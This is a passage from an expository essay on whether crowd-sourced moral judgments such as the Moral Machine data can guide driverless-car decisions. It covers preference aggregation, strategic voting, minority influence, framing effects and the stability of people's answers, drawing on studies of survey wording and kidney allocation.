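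In simulations, the accuracy of the averaging step rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew. The Moral Machine data had no true answer to compare with, because nobody knows what 1.3 million visitors would collectively choose in a new dilemma. So the researchers drew visitors at random, generated rankings from their fitted models, and found the Borda winner. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the average weights gave the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

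These are good results for a shortcut, because they show that one list of weights can stand in for 1.3 million fitted models. They don't show that the fitted models describe the visitors. The test also treats strong preferences the same way the system does. In the example with three voters, the fitted probabilities of choosing A are 58%, 58% and 16%, which average to 44%. The benchmark would also choose B, so the test would count the decision as accurate.

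The paper lists other limits. Visitors may have been badly informed or hasty, though the group believed that much of this noise cancels out. The choice of features is contentious because it includes gender and profession but omits probabilities and degrees of harm. The group attributes some of these limits to the first implementation rather than the approach, and there is some evidence for this from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. Several of the group's members helped apply the same approach there. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. That is a much better basis for a rule, but those voters knew the problem from their own work, and no such group exists for fatal crashes.

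Fitting a single list of weights to everybody's pooled answers is simpler than fitting individual models first, but the result can go against what most or even all voters prefer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) sets two tests for combining preferences into linear scores. If every voter prefers a to b, the result should rank a above b (Pareto optimality). If some linear scoring agrees with the majority on every pair, the result should too (pairwise majority consistency). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the usual ways of fitting one linear model to pooled comparisons fail both tests. These include the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the one above. It gives each option a positive score, and an option's probability of winning a comparison is its share of the two scores' total. In the counterexample, every voter prefers one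 of two almost identical options, but the best-fitting model ranks the other one higher.

The restriction to linear scores causes the trouble. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), without this restriction the optimal Bradley–Terry scores give the same ranking as the Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences. Averaging the voters' weights also passes the unanimity test, because if every voter's score is higher for *a* than for *b*, the average score is too. But it fails the majority test, as in the example with three voters.

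### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how averaging affects a group that disagrees with everyone else. They assumed a population of two groups, with everyone in a group having the same weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which outcome scores highest, so only the direction of the weights matters, and they represented each group's weights as an arrow of the same length. They also assumed that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions.

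Under these assumptions, two groups whose arrows are θ degrees apart disagree about a share θ/180 of all dilemmas. At 90 degrees they disagree about half, and at 180 degrees about everything. The average arrow lies somewhere between the two. The minority gets its way in the dilemmas where the average differs from the majority, so its share of the disputed cases is:

(angle between the majority and the average) ÷ (angle between the majority and the minority)

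If the majority's arrow is (1, 0) and a 30% minority's arrow is at right angles to it, at (0, 1), the average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). This average is 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. If the two arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15). The average is then 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 18.8/150 of the disputes, or about 12.5%.

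| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it, and an arrow's length has no effect on decisions.

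Averaging gives minorities less than proportional influence, but more than they would have under a majority vote on each dilemma, where a 30% minority would lose every dispute. Whether influence should be proportional depends partly on what the minority wants. Few people would think it unfair if those who want cars to spare executives before homeless people got their way less often than their numbers would suggest.

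#### Strategic voting

All this assumes honest answers. Feffer and colleagues then let each group report whatever arrow serves it best. They proved that the majority wins all the disputes in every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own.

The majority can always cancel the minority's influence by exaggerating. Suppose 70% of people care only about the number of lives, (1, 0), and 30% care only about protecting passengers, (0, 1). If both groups are honest, the average gives some weight to passengers. But the majority can feign hostility to passengers by reporting (0.90, −0.43). The weighted sum is then 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0), which gives no weight to passengers, as the majority wanted. The minority can't counter this by exaggerating, because (0, 1) already pulls the average as far towards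 passengers as its numbers allow.

The minority's pull is at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), where α is its share of the population. For a 30% minority, that is about 25.4 degrees, so an equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than 180 − 25.4 = 154.6 degrees apart. Beyond that, one group or the other always has a reason to change its report.

The theorem is more worrying for a future consultation than for the existing data. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not report weights directly, and they did not know what others had answered. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not collude, as long as each knows the group sizes and the direction of the average. But one visitor among 1.3 million can hardly move the average, and so has little reason to work out a dishonest answer. An organised campaign would have more reason, and if people knew that answers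 on an open website would be used to program cars, a manufacturer that wanted its passengers protected could organise one. The campaign might not need many people, because arrows differ in length in the system that Noothigattu and colleagues built. A participant who answered every dilemma by the same single feature would get a longer arrow, and so more influence on the average.

### Other ways to combine the verdicts

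Medians are the usual remedy for exaggeration, since an extreme answer moves a median no further than a moderate one on the same side. In the model with two groups, taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie. But each median is then the majority's weight, so the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the arrows, does not prevent manipulation in general.

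Random dictatorship means drawing one person at random and using that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answers matter only if that person is drawn, and a 30% minority has exactly a 30% chance of deciding. Feffer and colleagues note that it solves every problem they found with averaging. They also report the usual objections, that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. For cars, a single draw could also put a very eccentric person in charge of every crash, while a new draw for each crash would let two identical crashes kill different people only because the draws differed.

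Some voting rules are designed to give voters proportional influence over a series of decisions without a lottery, for example by giving people who lost earlier decisions more say in later ones. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests five of them on Moral Machine data. Approval voting, which picks the option that most voters approve, agreed with a single model fitted to everyone's data in 84% of rounds, and both agreed less often with the proportional rules. The choice of rule therefore affects decisions when the voters are separate models rather than one imaginary electorate. Taking turns is a sensible way to share out a budget or a committee's time, but it is much less attractive for crashes, where a pedestrian might die because the voters who would have spared her had won the previous case.

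Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should rule out rather than which single option should win. Under one of their rules, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all rank enough of the other options above it. The number required depends on the group's size. With ten possible policies, a united 30% minority could block the two it ranks last. This would protect people from rules they find intolerable, but it suits legislation better than a driving computer because someone still has to choose among the remaining options. It also requires data on what people find unacceptable, which the Moral Machine's forced choices did not record.

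Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula is enough, and they recommend discussion among the people affected alongside any vote. Discussion might narrow the angle between the groups' preferences, which by their figures would bring the minority closer to its share. If people still disagree afterward, someone has to pick an aggregation rule.

### Using verdicts only to break ties

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave public verdicts a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, and the researchers used public judgments to choose among them.

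The kidney allocation study began with an open-ended survey about which features should count. Each of 100 people named four attributes that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and ten times as something to ignore, though the instructions had given age as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three attributes, whereas the Moral Machine's designers had chosen its nine factors themselves.

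Each attribute then got two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. That makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, making 8,092 comparisons. Each person answered twice as many questions as the average Moral Machine visitor, about a far simpler set of options. They chose the young, otherwise healthy light drinker in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 6.4%.

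The group turned these choices into Bradley–Terry scores. The most preferred patient type scored 1.00, the next 0.24, and the least preferred 0.003. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that achieve that number.

Noothigattu and colleagues objected to the scores because choosing a young patient over an old one 90% of the time does not mean that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry and tested it by replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, which kept only the order of the patient types. The simulated matches barely changed, which suggests that the order is nearly all that matters for breaking ties.

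The objection applies with more force to the driverless-car system. Its weights also come from how reliably people choose one thing over another, and the car has to use the sizes of those weights, not just their order, to decide questions such as whether one girl outweighs three elderly men.

Breaking ties still matters to patients. In 20 simulated runs of five years each, both the ordinary algorithm and the adapted one matched about 61.7% of pairs, but the adapted one matched the most preferred type of patient nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, since the others usually find a match anyway. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They would first want doctors, patients and donors to be involved, and whoever makes the judgments to have expert advice, for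 example on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

### Which mistakes cancel out

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) gives the main argument that a crowd's verdict is better than its members' verdicts. It suggests that a system combining many people's moral views might be morally better than any one of them, because individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

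The classic version of this idea is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

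The theorem applies only if the question has a correct answer. Noothigattu and colleagues started from the view that no agreed moral principles were available, and proposed society's opinion as an approximation. If there is no fact about whether a car should spare one girl or two elderly men, combining opinions may still be a fair compromise, but nobody can claim that the result is more accurate than the individual opinions.

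It also needs voters who are right more often than wrong. If each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. At the scale of the Moral Machine, even if each voter were right 49% of the time, the majority would almost certainly be wrong.

Independence is the most fragile condition. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) treats votes as noisy perceptions of a correct outcome to find which voting rules give the best estimate of it. If votes are independent given the correct outcome, only some common rules can give the best estimate. Without independence, every voting rule gives the best estimate under some pattern of noise, so this approach gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

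Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, calculates how little dependence between voters is enough to lose the guarantee. In the model he uses, each voter copies a common influence with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Suppose voters who judge alone are right 60% of the time. If the common influence is wrong, the share of correct votes is 0.6 × (1 − π), which falls below half once π exceeds one sixth. Beyond that point, a very large crowd is right only when the influence is right. If the influence is as reliable as a single voter, a million voters are then no more accurate than one. In that case, a π of one sixth corresponds to a correlation between any two votes of 1/36, or just under 0.03.

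The same distinction can be written in terms of the weights. Suppose there is a list of weights β* that well-informed and unbiased people would agree on. A visitor's fitted weights are then:

βᵢ = β* + b + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the visitor's own error and b is the error that all visitors share. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, their effect on the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of visitors, so averaging over 1.3 million people reduces it more than a thousandfold. The average is therefore very close to β* + b, since averaging does not reduce b.

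Many of the errors on the site, such as careless clicks and hitting the wrong side of the screen, probably belong in eᵢ. Visitors who clicked completely at random have weights that point in no particular direction, so they shorten the average weight vector without changing its direction, and the car's decisions stay the same. Noothigattu and colleagues were right to expect this kind of noise to cancel.

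The term b includes any prejudice that most visitors share and the effect of anything missing from the dilemmas. Nobody saw a probability of death, for example, so averaging cannot recover how people would weigh one. Reducing b requires correcting the judgments before combining them, or choosing different people or questions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a method of this kind for kidney allocation, designed to deal with ignorance, confusion and bias in the input judgments.

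Conitzer and colleagues warn that the wording of a dilemma can also shift people's answers in a consistent direction. They add that a system meant to make coherent moral judgments may have to avoid such effects, while one meant only to predict people's judgments would have to reproduce them. Every Moral Machine visitor saw the same style of drawing under the same question, so any bias this introduced affects all 18 million comparisons.

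## Do the verdicts change with the way the question is put?

Visitors to the Moral Machine answered every dilemma in the same format, so their verdicts cannot show how they would have answered if the question had been put differently. Other researchers have tested this by keeping the dilemma the same and changing the available answers, the wording, the order or the background information. When a morally irrelevant change of this kind alters people's answers, psychologists call it a framing effect.

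### Letting people refuse to choose

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that forced choice had produced some of the Moral Machine's results, because visitors could not say that a feature should be ignored. They therefore ran a survey with and without that option. They distinguished personal features of the victims, such as age or status, from structural features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk or whether the car has to swerve.

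In April 2019 the researchers recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country by age, gender and ethnicity. After excluding everyone who failed an attention check, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. The survey asked about each of the Moral Machine's factors except species, one at a time. The researchers randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two answers, for example that cars should kill elderly people to save children, or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

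Participants given two answers reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern. Those given equal treatment as a third answer chose it more often than either alternative on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. On gender, 87.7% of participants with two answers chose to save the women, while 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment.

The two percentages come from different people, but random assignment makes the groups comparable. So at least 87.7 + 97.9 − 100 = 85.6% of people would save women if they had to choose and would prefer not to choose. These answers are consistent, because someone can believe that gender should never decide who dies and still pick the woman when given only two options. But a lawmaker who sees only the forced choice cannot tell whether that person wants gender in the rule.

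The 87.7% is also much higher than the Moral Machine's own figure. Visitors to the site spared women in 50–65% of the gender dilemmas, depending on the country. Those dilemmas usually included other considerations, such as who was jaywalking or who was inside the car, so a slight preference for women often made no difference. Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only gender, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer.

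Bigman and Gray checked whether people liked "treat equally" only because it didn't mention killing. In July 2019 they surveyed another 843 Americans and reworded the third answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, status and fitness (88.8% for fitness). Legality was the exception, with 53.1% now wanting cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

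In a further survey, 993 Americans chose which of two driverless cars should be allowed on the road. One used only structural features, such as the number of lives, and the other also used personal features, including age, gender and status. The structural car won 89.9% of the votes. This shows that people reject using the personal features together, but not that they reject each one. Someone who wanted age to count, but not gender or status, could not vote for that and would probably have chosen the structural car.

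### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* printed alongside the critique, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agree that the method of measurement can affect the results, but they argue that the new method has its own bias. The word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not the third, which makes the third more attractive at a glance. They point out that it would be just as accurate to write that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". With Bigman and Gray's reworded answer, which falls somewhere between these two versions, the share of people choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

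Wording may not account for the whole drop, because the original survey used balanced samples from two countries, while the reworded one used a convenience sample of Americans from Mechanical Turk. Still, a shift of that size can change the majority where opinion is divided, as it apparently did on legality. The reworded survey still shows little support for sparing women over men, since the share who wanted cars to disregard gender fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%.

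The team also argues that visitors could have ignored a feature by choosing inconsistently on it. If millions of them had wanted cars to ignore age and had chosen accordingly, age would have ranked last among the nine factors.

The arithmetic is right, but Bigman and Gray's data suggest that people don't behave this way. If the 97.9% who would rather disregard gender had answered inconsistently when they had to choose, they would have split about evenly, and no more than 51% of all participants would have saved the women. In fact 87.7% did. The defence works better for the Moral Machine's own dilemmas, where visitors had other features to decide by, which may partly explain why the site's effect for gender was so small. But it requires visitors to realise, without instruction, that the way to vote against a feature is to answer inconsistently.

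The reply is more convincing about what separate questions leave out. A respondent who says that cars should save more lives, and also that they should spare people who obey the law, has not said what a car should do when it must choose between three jaywalkers and one law-abiding pedestrian. Conjoint analysis was designed to measure such trade-offs. The team also offers some data from the site's sliders, which have a neutral midpoint. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the different methods measure a single stable set of preferences or parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If the preferences are fragmented, the public would not yet have a real view on some of these questions for a better questionnaire to uncover.

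### Equal treatment needs a decision rule

If a car must kill either a woman or a man, an instruction to treat them equally does not tell the software what to do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the people who chose "equality" mainly wanted impartiality, which means leaving the personal features of possible victims out of the decision. They take the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom impartiality is purely negative. It excludes certain reasons for a decision but does not supply others, so a programmer also needs a decision rule. Several rules are impartial:

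- Inaction: the car stays on course.
- Random choice: the software in effect tosses a coin.
- Alternation: cars stay on course in one crash and swerve in the next.
- Saving as many lives as possible.

These rules can produce very different results. If a woman is in the car's path and the car can save her only by swerving into a man, inaction kills her. This is impartial because her gender played no part, but it gives her no chance of surviving, whereas a random choice would give her an even chance. Or suppose the car is about to hit a mother and her child, and it can swerve left and kill only the child or right and kill only the mother. Inaction kills both. Saving the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction. A sensible program would need two rules, one to save as many people as possible and another to choose at random between the options that remain.

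Paulo and colleagues tested three of the rules (inaction, random choice and alternation) on 102 people in November 2023. The participants decided between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. They saw each dilemma three times, each time with a different rule as the third, impartial answer. They chose the impartial answer 68% of the time overall, with 90% for gender, 74% for status and 41% for age. In the other 59% of choices about age, they saved the child.

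The majority view on whether cars should treat young and old equally depends on how the impartial answer is worded. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, 77% of people chose equal treatment when the answer did not mention killing, and 61% chose it when the answer did. Support was lowest, at 41%, for rules that spelled out how a child might die. Sampling error alone probably does not explain the gap between 61% and 41%, since with 102 people it is about ten points in either direction. But the surveys also differed in other ways, and Paulo and colleagues warn that the figures are hard to compare.

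#### Inaction

Participants chose the impartial answer most often when it meant staying on course (76%), and less often when it meant a random choice (67%) or alternation (61%). Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports a similar result from research by the psychologist Björn Meder, in which people generally preferred a car to stay in its lane and found this morally acceptable even when it did not minimise the expected harm.

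This seems to conflict with the Moral Machine, where staying on course had the smallest effect of the nine factors, but the two results are compatible if people treat inaction as a fallback. Visitors to the site could nearly always base their choice on another difference between the groups, and few would let a child die just to keep the car from swerving. People who have decided to disregard who the victims are can no longer use most of those differences, and staying on course is a simple way to decide without choosing a victim.

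#### Random choice

A coin toss also avoids choosing a victim. In a 2021 study by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, cited by Paulo and colleagues, participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular social group, even when it was not the group they would have favoured. Cars that killed at random provoked less outrage, which De Freitas and Cikara took as a preference for randomness. Paulo and colleagues think that people merely accept randomness because it is impartial, and the greater popularity of inaction in their own survey supports this interpretation.

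Some people, though, want a random choice even when there is a good impartial alternative. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment at a German university in which students earned an average of about €8.70 each for a tedious task. A decider then had to cancel either one person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. Cancelling one person's earnings does less harm. Of 50 deciders whose choices had real consequences, 48% did that and 46% let the computer pick. Among 52 who decided hypothetically, the figures were 56% and 35%. The groups are too small to show that real stakes make people more likely to choose randomly.

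When the researchers asked 72 other students to divide points for morality between the possible decisions, half gave the most points to letting the computer pick, and 46% to cancelling one person's earnings. The deciders may therefore not have randomised just to avoid responsibility.

Bodenschatz and colleagues then gave Americans a dilemma with the same structure, in which a driverless car could kill one pedestrian, kill two, or choose at random. Of 389 respondents, 68% wanted it to kill the one and 31% wanted a random choice. In another scenario, an algorithm had to send one specialist to either of two Covid patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Here 51% of 372 respondents preferred a random choice. A random choice was evidently more attractive when people could not easily say which outcome was better.

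The answer also depends on what researchers ask about the coin toss. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, slightly more respondents said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules, yet they rated random decisions as the most just. Randomness may also have a commercial advantage. In *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, Bodenschatz (2025) considers whether it could help persuade people who approve of cars that save the most lives but won't buy one that is certain to sacrifice them. A car that chose at random would give its owner some chance of survival.

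### Wording and order

The dispute over the word "kill" is part of a much older line of research. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72% chose the certain programme. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

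McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in total. In the experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people choosing an option. Small studies with weak results were conspicuously missing from the literature, probably because journals are less likely to publish them. A statistical correction for the missing studies reduced the difference to 0.22 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 46% and 54%.

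Suppose a change of wording had the corrected effect on the Moral Machine's dilemmas, and worked against the published results. The share of verdicts sparing the young would fall from 75% to about 67%, and even the uncorrected effect would leave a majority of 56%. But the corrected effect would lower the share for staying on course from 53% to about 44%, reversing the preference. These estimates are rough because most of the experiments used some version of the disease problem, in which one option is a gamble, and the Moral Machine had no gambles. McDonald and colleagues do mention evidence from trolley cases, where more people agreed to act when the options were described as saving people than when they were described as killing them.

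A separate dispute concerns how much framing effects matter for moral knowledge. The philosopher Joshua May argues that they affect only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. In a reply, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues reject his estimates and say that the effects would be a problem even if he were right. One problem with such estimates is that a difference between two groups does not show how many people a change of wording would sway. If 40% choose an option under one wording and 60% under another, at least 20% of people would change their answer. The number could be far higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

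The order of the questions matters too. In trolley-type dilemmas, fewer people approve of flipping the switch if they have just considered pushing the man off the footbridge, perhaps because they want to be consistent after condemning the push. *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Klenk, 2021) reviewed 53 articles and found 36 features of the situation that influence people's answers to such dilemmas. Some of these, such as whether the agent flips a switch or pushes someone, may be morally relevant, so they are not all framing effects. It is harder to argue that the order of the questions is morally relevant.

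The order of the dilemmas is probably a minor problem for the Moral Machine. The software drew them at random, so no single sequence could influence everyone, and the team found only small differences in answers across the 13 positions in a session. Language is another concern. Klenk cites several studies in which people who read a dilemma in a foreign language were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The Moral Machine was available only in English for its first months, so many early visitors outside the English-speaking world read the dilemmas in a foreign language. This could have strengthened the preference for saving more lives in some countries, although visitors who relied on the pictures would have been less affected.

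### What people believe the law requires

The Moral Machine's pictures showed who was crossing legally, but visitors had to make their own assumptions about the law for driverless cars. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, tested whether such assumptions matter. He gave 952 American adults a story in which a driverless car, run by an AI system named Charlie, swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads toward two cyclists. The car can hit them, or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger.

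Huang randomly varied one sentence of the story. Some participants read that the law requires cars to protect their own passengers first, others that it requires cars to minimise casualties without favouring passengers, and the rest that it says nothing about such a case. All of them then learned that Charlie had chosen the ditch, and judged that decision.

| What participants read about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
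|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Says nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

A single sentence about the law raised the share of participants who thought the sacrifice was morally required from 31% to 45%. In every group, far more people considered the sacrifice required than prohibited. Huang acknowledges that some participants may have guessed what he was testing, because they had to answer a question about the law before giving their judgment.

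Participants who take the law into account may be responding to a morally relevant fact, since passengers who were promised legal protection may have a legitimate complaint when the car sacrifices them. But when lawmakers cite moral opinion in support of a rule, their argument may be circular, because existing law may have helped to form that opinion. Huang describes a feedback loop in which an early and perhaps arbitrary legal choice changes people's moral judgments, which then increase support for the same law. Traffic law also varies between countries, so some of the national differences in the Moral Machine data could reflect what participants believed the law to be.

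### Asking the same person again

Surveys like the Moral Machine also rely on people giving the same answer if they are asked again a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in a format close to the Moral Machine's, asking participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, based on features such as the years of life each would gain. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that participants would not recognise the pairs.

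On pairs where nearly everybody agreed, participants hardly ever changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer around 10–18% of the time. In the larger of two studies, only five of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. Someone answering 20 repetitions by coin toss would depart from their more frequent answer about 41% of the time, so participants were far more consistent than chance. But if a person departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research on trolley-type dilemmas in which 8–20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not make the sacrifice.

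Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They could correct each choice before it counted, but did so less than 2% of the time. Answers were least stable when a participant's own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores, which suggests that people waver when they find the decision close.

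Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often on pairs with many competing considerations. Some appeared to use fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that a changed answer might reflect fatigue or progress, and the choices alone don't show which. It is therefore unclear whether a system built to follow people's preferences should use the earlier answer, the later one or neither.

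This kind of instability distorts the Moral Machine's averages much less than a framing effect does. Suppose that 80% of people favour the young, and that everybody gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. The young then survive in 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14 = about 72% of the dilemmas. The preference looks weaker than it is, but it cannot reverse as long as both groups switch equally often. A change of wording can reverse it because it pushes people in one direction.

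Models of individual people are less stable. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session and compared the predictions. In the larger study, the predictions of two models of the same person from different days matched on about 80–83% of all possible pairs. For models of different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, the figure was 73–78%. Fitting error explains some of the mismatch within a person, since even models fitted to a perfectly consistent imaginary participant matched on only 89% of pairs. But each of these models was fitted to about 60 answers, while the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built used about 14 per visitor.

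### Which findings hold in every format

The preference for saving more lives varies in strength with the way the question is put, but it never reverses in these surveys. In Bigman and Gray's first survey, the number of lives was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most popular answer. Two thirds of the Americans in the crash scenario chose to save more people even when they could have left the choice to chance. When real money was at stake, the German students were almost evenly divided between doing the least harm and randomising.

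The results are different for personal features. The table compares the share of Moral Machine verdicts that favoured the young, the higher-status, the fitter and the female characters with the share of answers in later surveys that disregarded the feature.

| Feature | Moral Machine verdicts, by country | Disregard it: Bigman and Gray, reworded | Disregard it: Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
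| Age | 70–80% | 61% | 41% |
| Status | 60–75% | 85% | 74% |
| Fitness | 53–63% | 89% | not asked |
| Gender | 50–65% | 93% | 90% |

However researchers ask the question, people are most willing to let age count, then status, and least willing to let gender count. The Moral Machine therefore did measure real differences in how willing people are to discriminate by each trait. But the preferences for saving women, fitter people and people of higher status appear only when respondents cannot decline to use those traits. When they can decline, large majorities do, under every wording tried so far. Presenting these three preferences as rules that the public wants would be a mistake.

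The results for legality and age fall in between. When "treat equally" was an option, more people chose it than chose to spare those who obey the law, but after the rewording a small majority wanted to spare the law-abiding. Support for disregarding age ranged from 77% to 41%, depending on the wording. On both questions, a government could get the majority it wanted by choosing the wording. Neither Bigman and Gray nor Paulo and colleagues asked about the preference for humans over pets, the strongest in the Moral Machine data, so it has not been tested in the same way.

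## Do the verdicts carry prejudice, and does that disqualify them?

Visitors to the Moral Machine spared executives over homeless people in about two thirds of the dilemmas that set one against the other, a worldwide effect of 0.35. Yet when asked directly on the site how much social status should count, visitors most often said it should not count at all.

### The sliders

The direct question came at the end of a session, and the 2018 article did not analyse the answers. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues explain that visitors who had finished 13 dilemmas could agree to help the team understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person. Visitors would set it closer to the baby the more strongly they wanted cars to favour the young, or at the midpoint if they wanted cars to treat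 both alike.

The final settings of 585,531 users matched the game's results on eight of the nine factors. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness, relation to the car and intervention, where players had shown weak preferences, but not for species, number, age or legality, where they had shown fairly strong ones. The exception was status, where equality was the most common setting even though players had shown a fairly strong preference for sparing higher-status people. The team interprets this gap as an implicit bias against lower-status victims, and thinks the visitors who showed it would probably be unhappy with cars that acted on it.

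The sliders' starting positions weaken this evidence. The software placed each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the answers they had just given, rather than in the middle. Someone who had spared the young found the age slider already set towards the baby and had to move it back to ask for equality. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, suggest that visitors may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions. Almost everyone moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 users, about a third, moved the least-used one. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis for each slider with only the people who had moved it, and the results were similar. That helps, but people who adjust a figure from a suggested starting point often adjust it too little.

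The finding on status is more reliable than the finding on age, because it went against the sliders' starting positions. Visitors had mostly spared the young in the game, so the strong preference for the young on the sliders may partly repeat the game's result. Bigman and Gray's reworded survey had no starting position, and 61% of its respondents wanted cars to disregard age. Visitors had mostly spared executives in the game too, but the most common slider setting for status was still equality.

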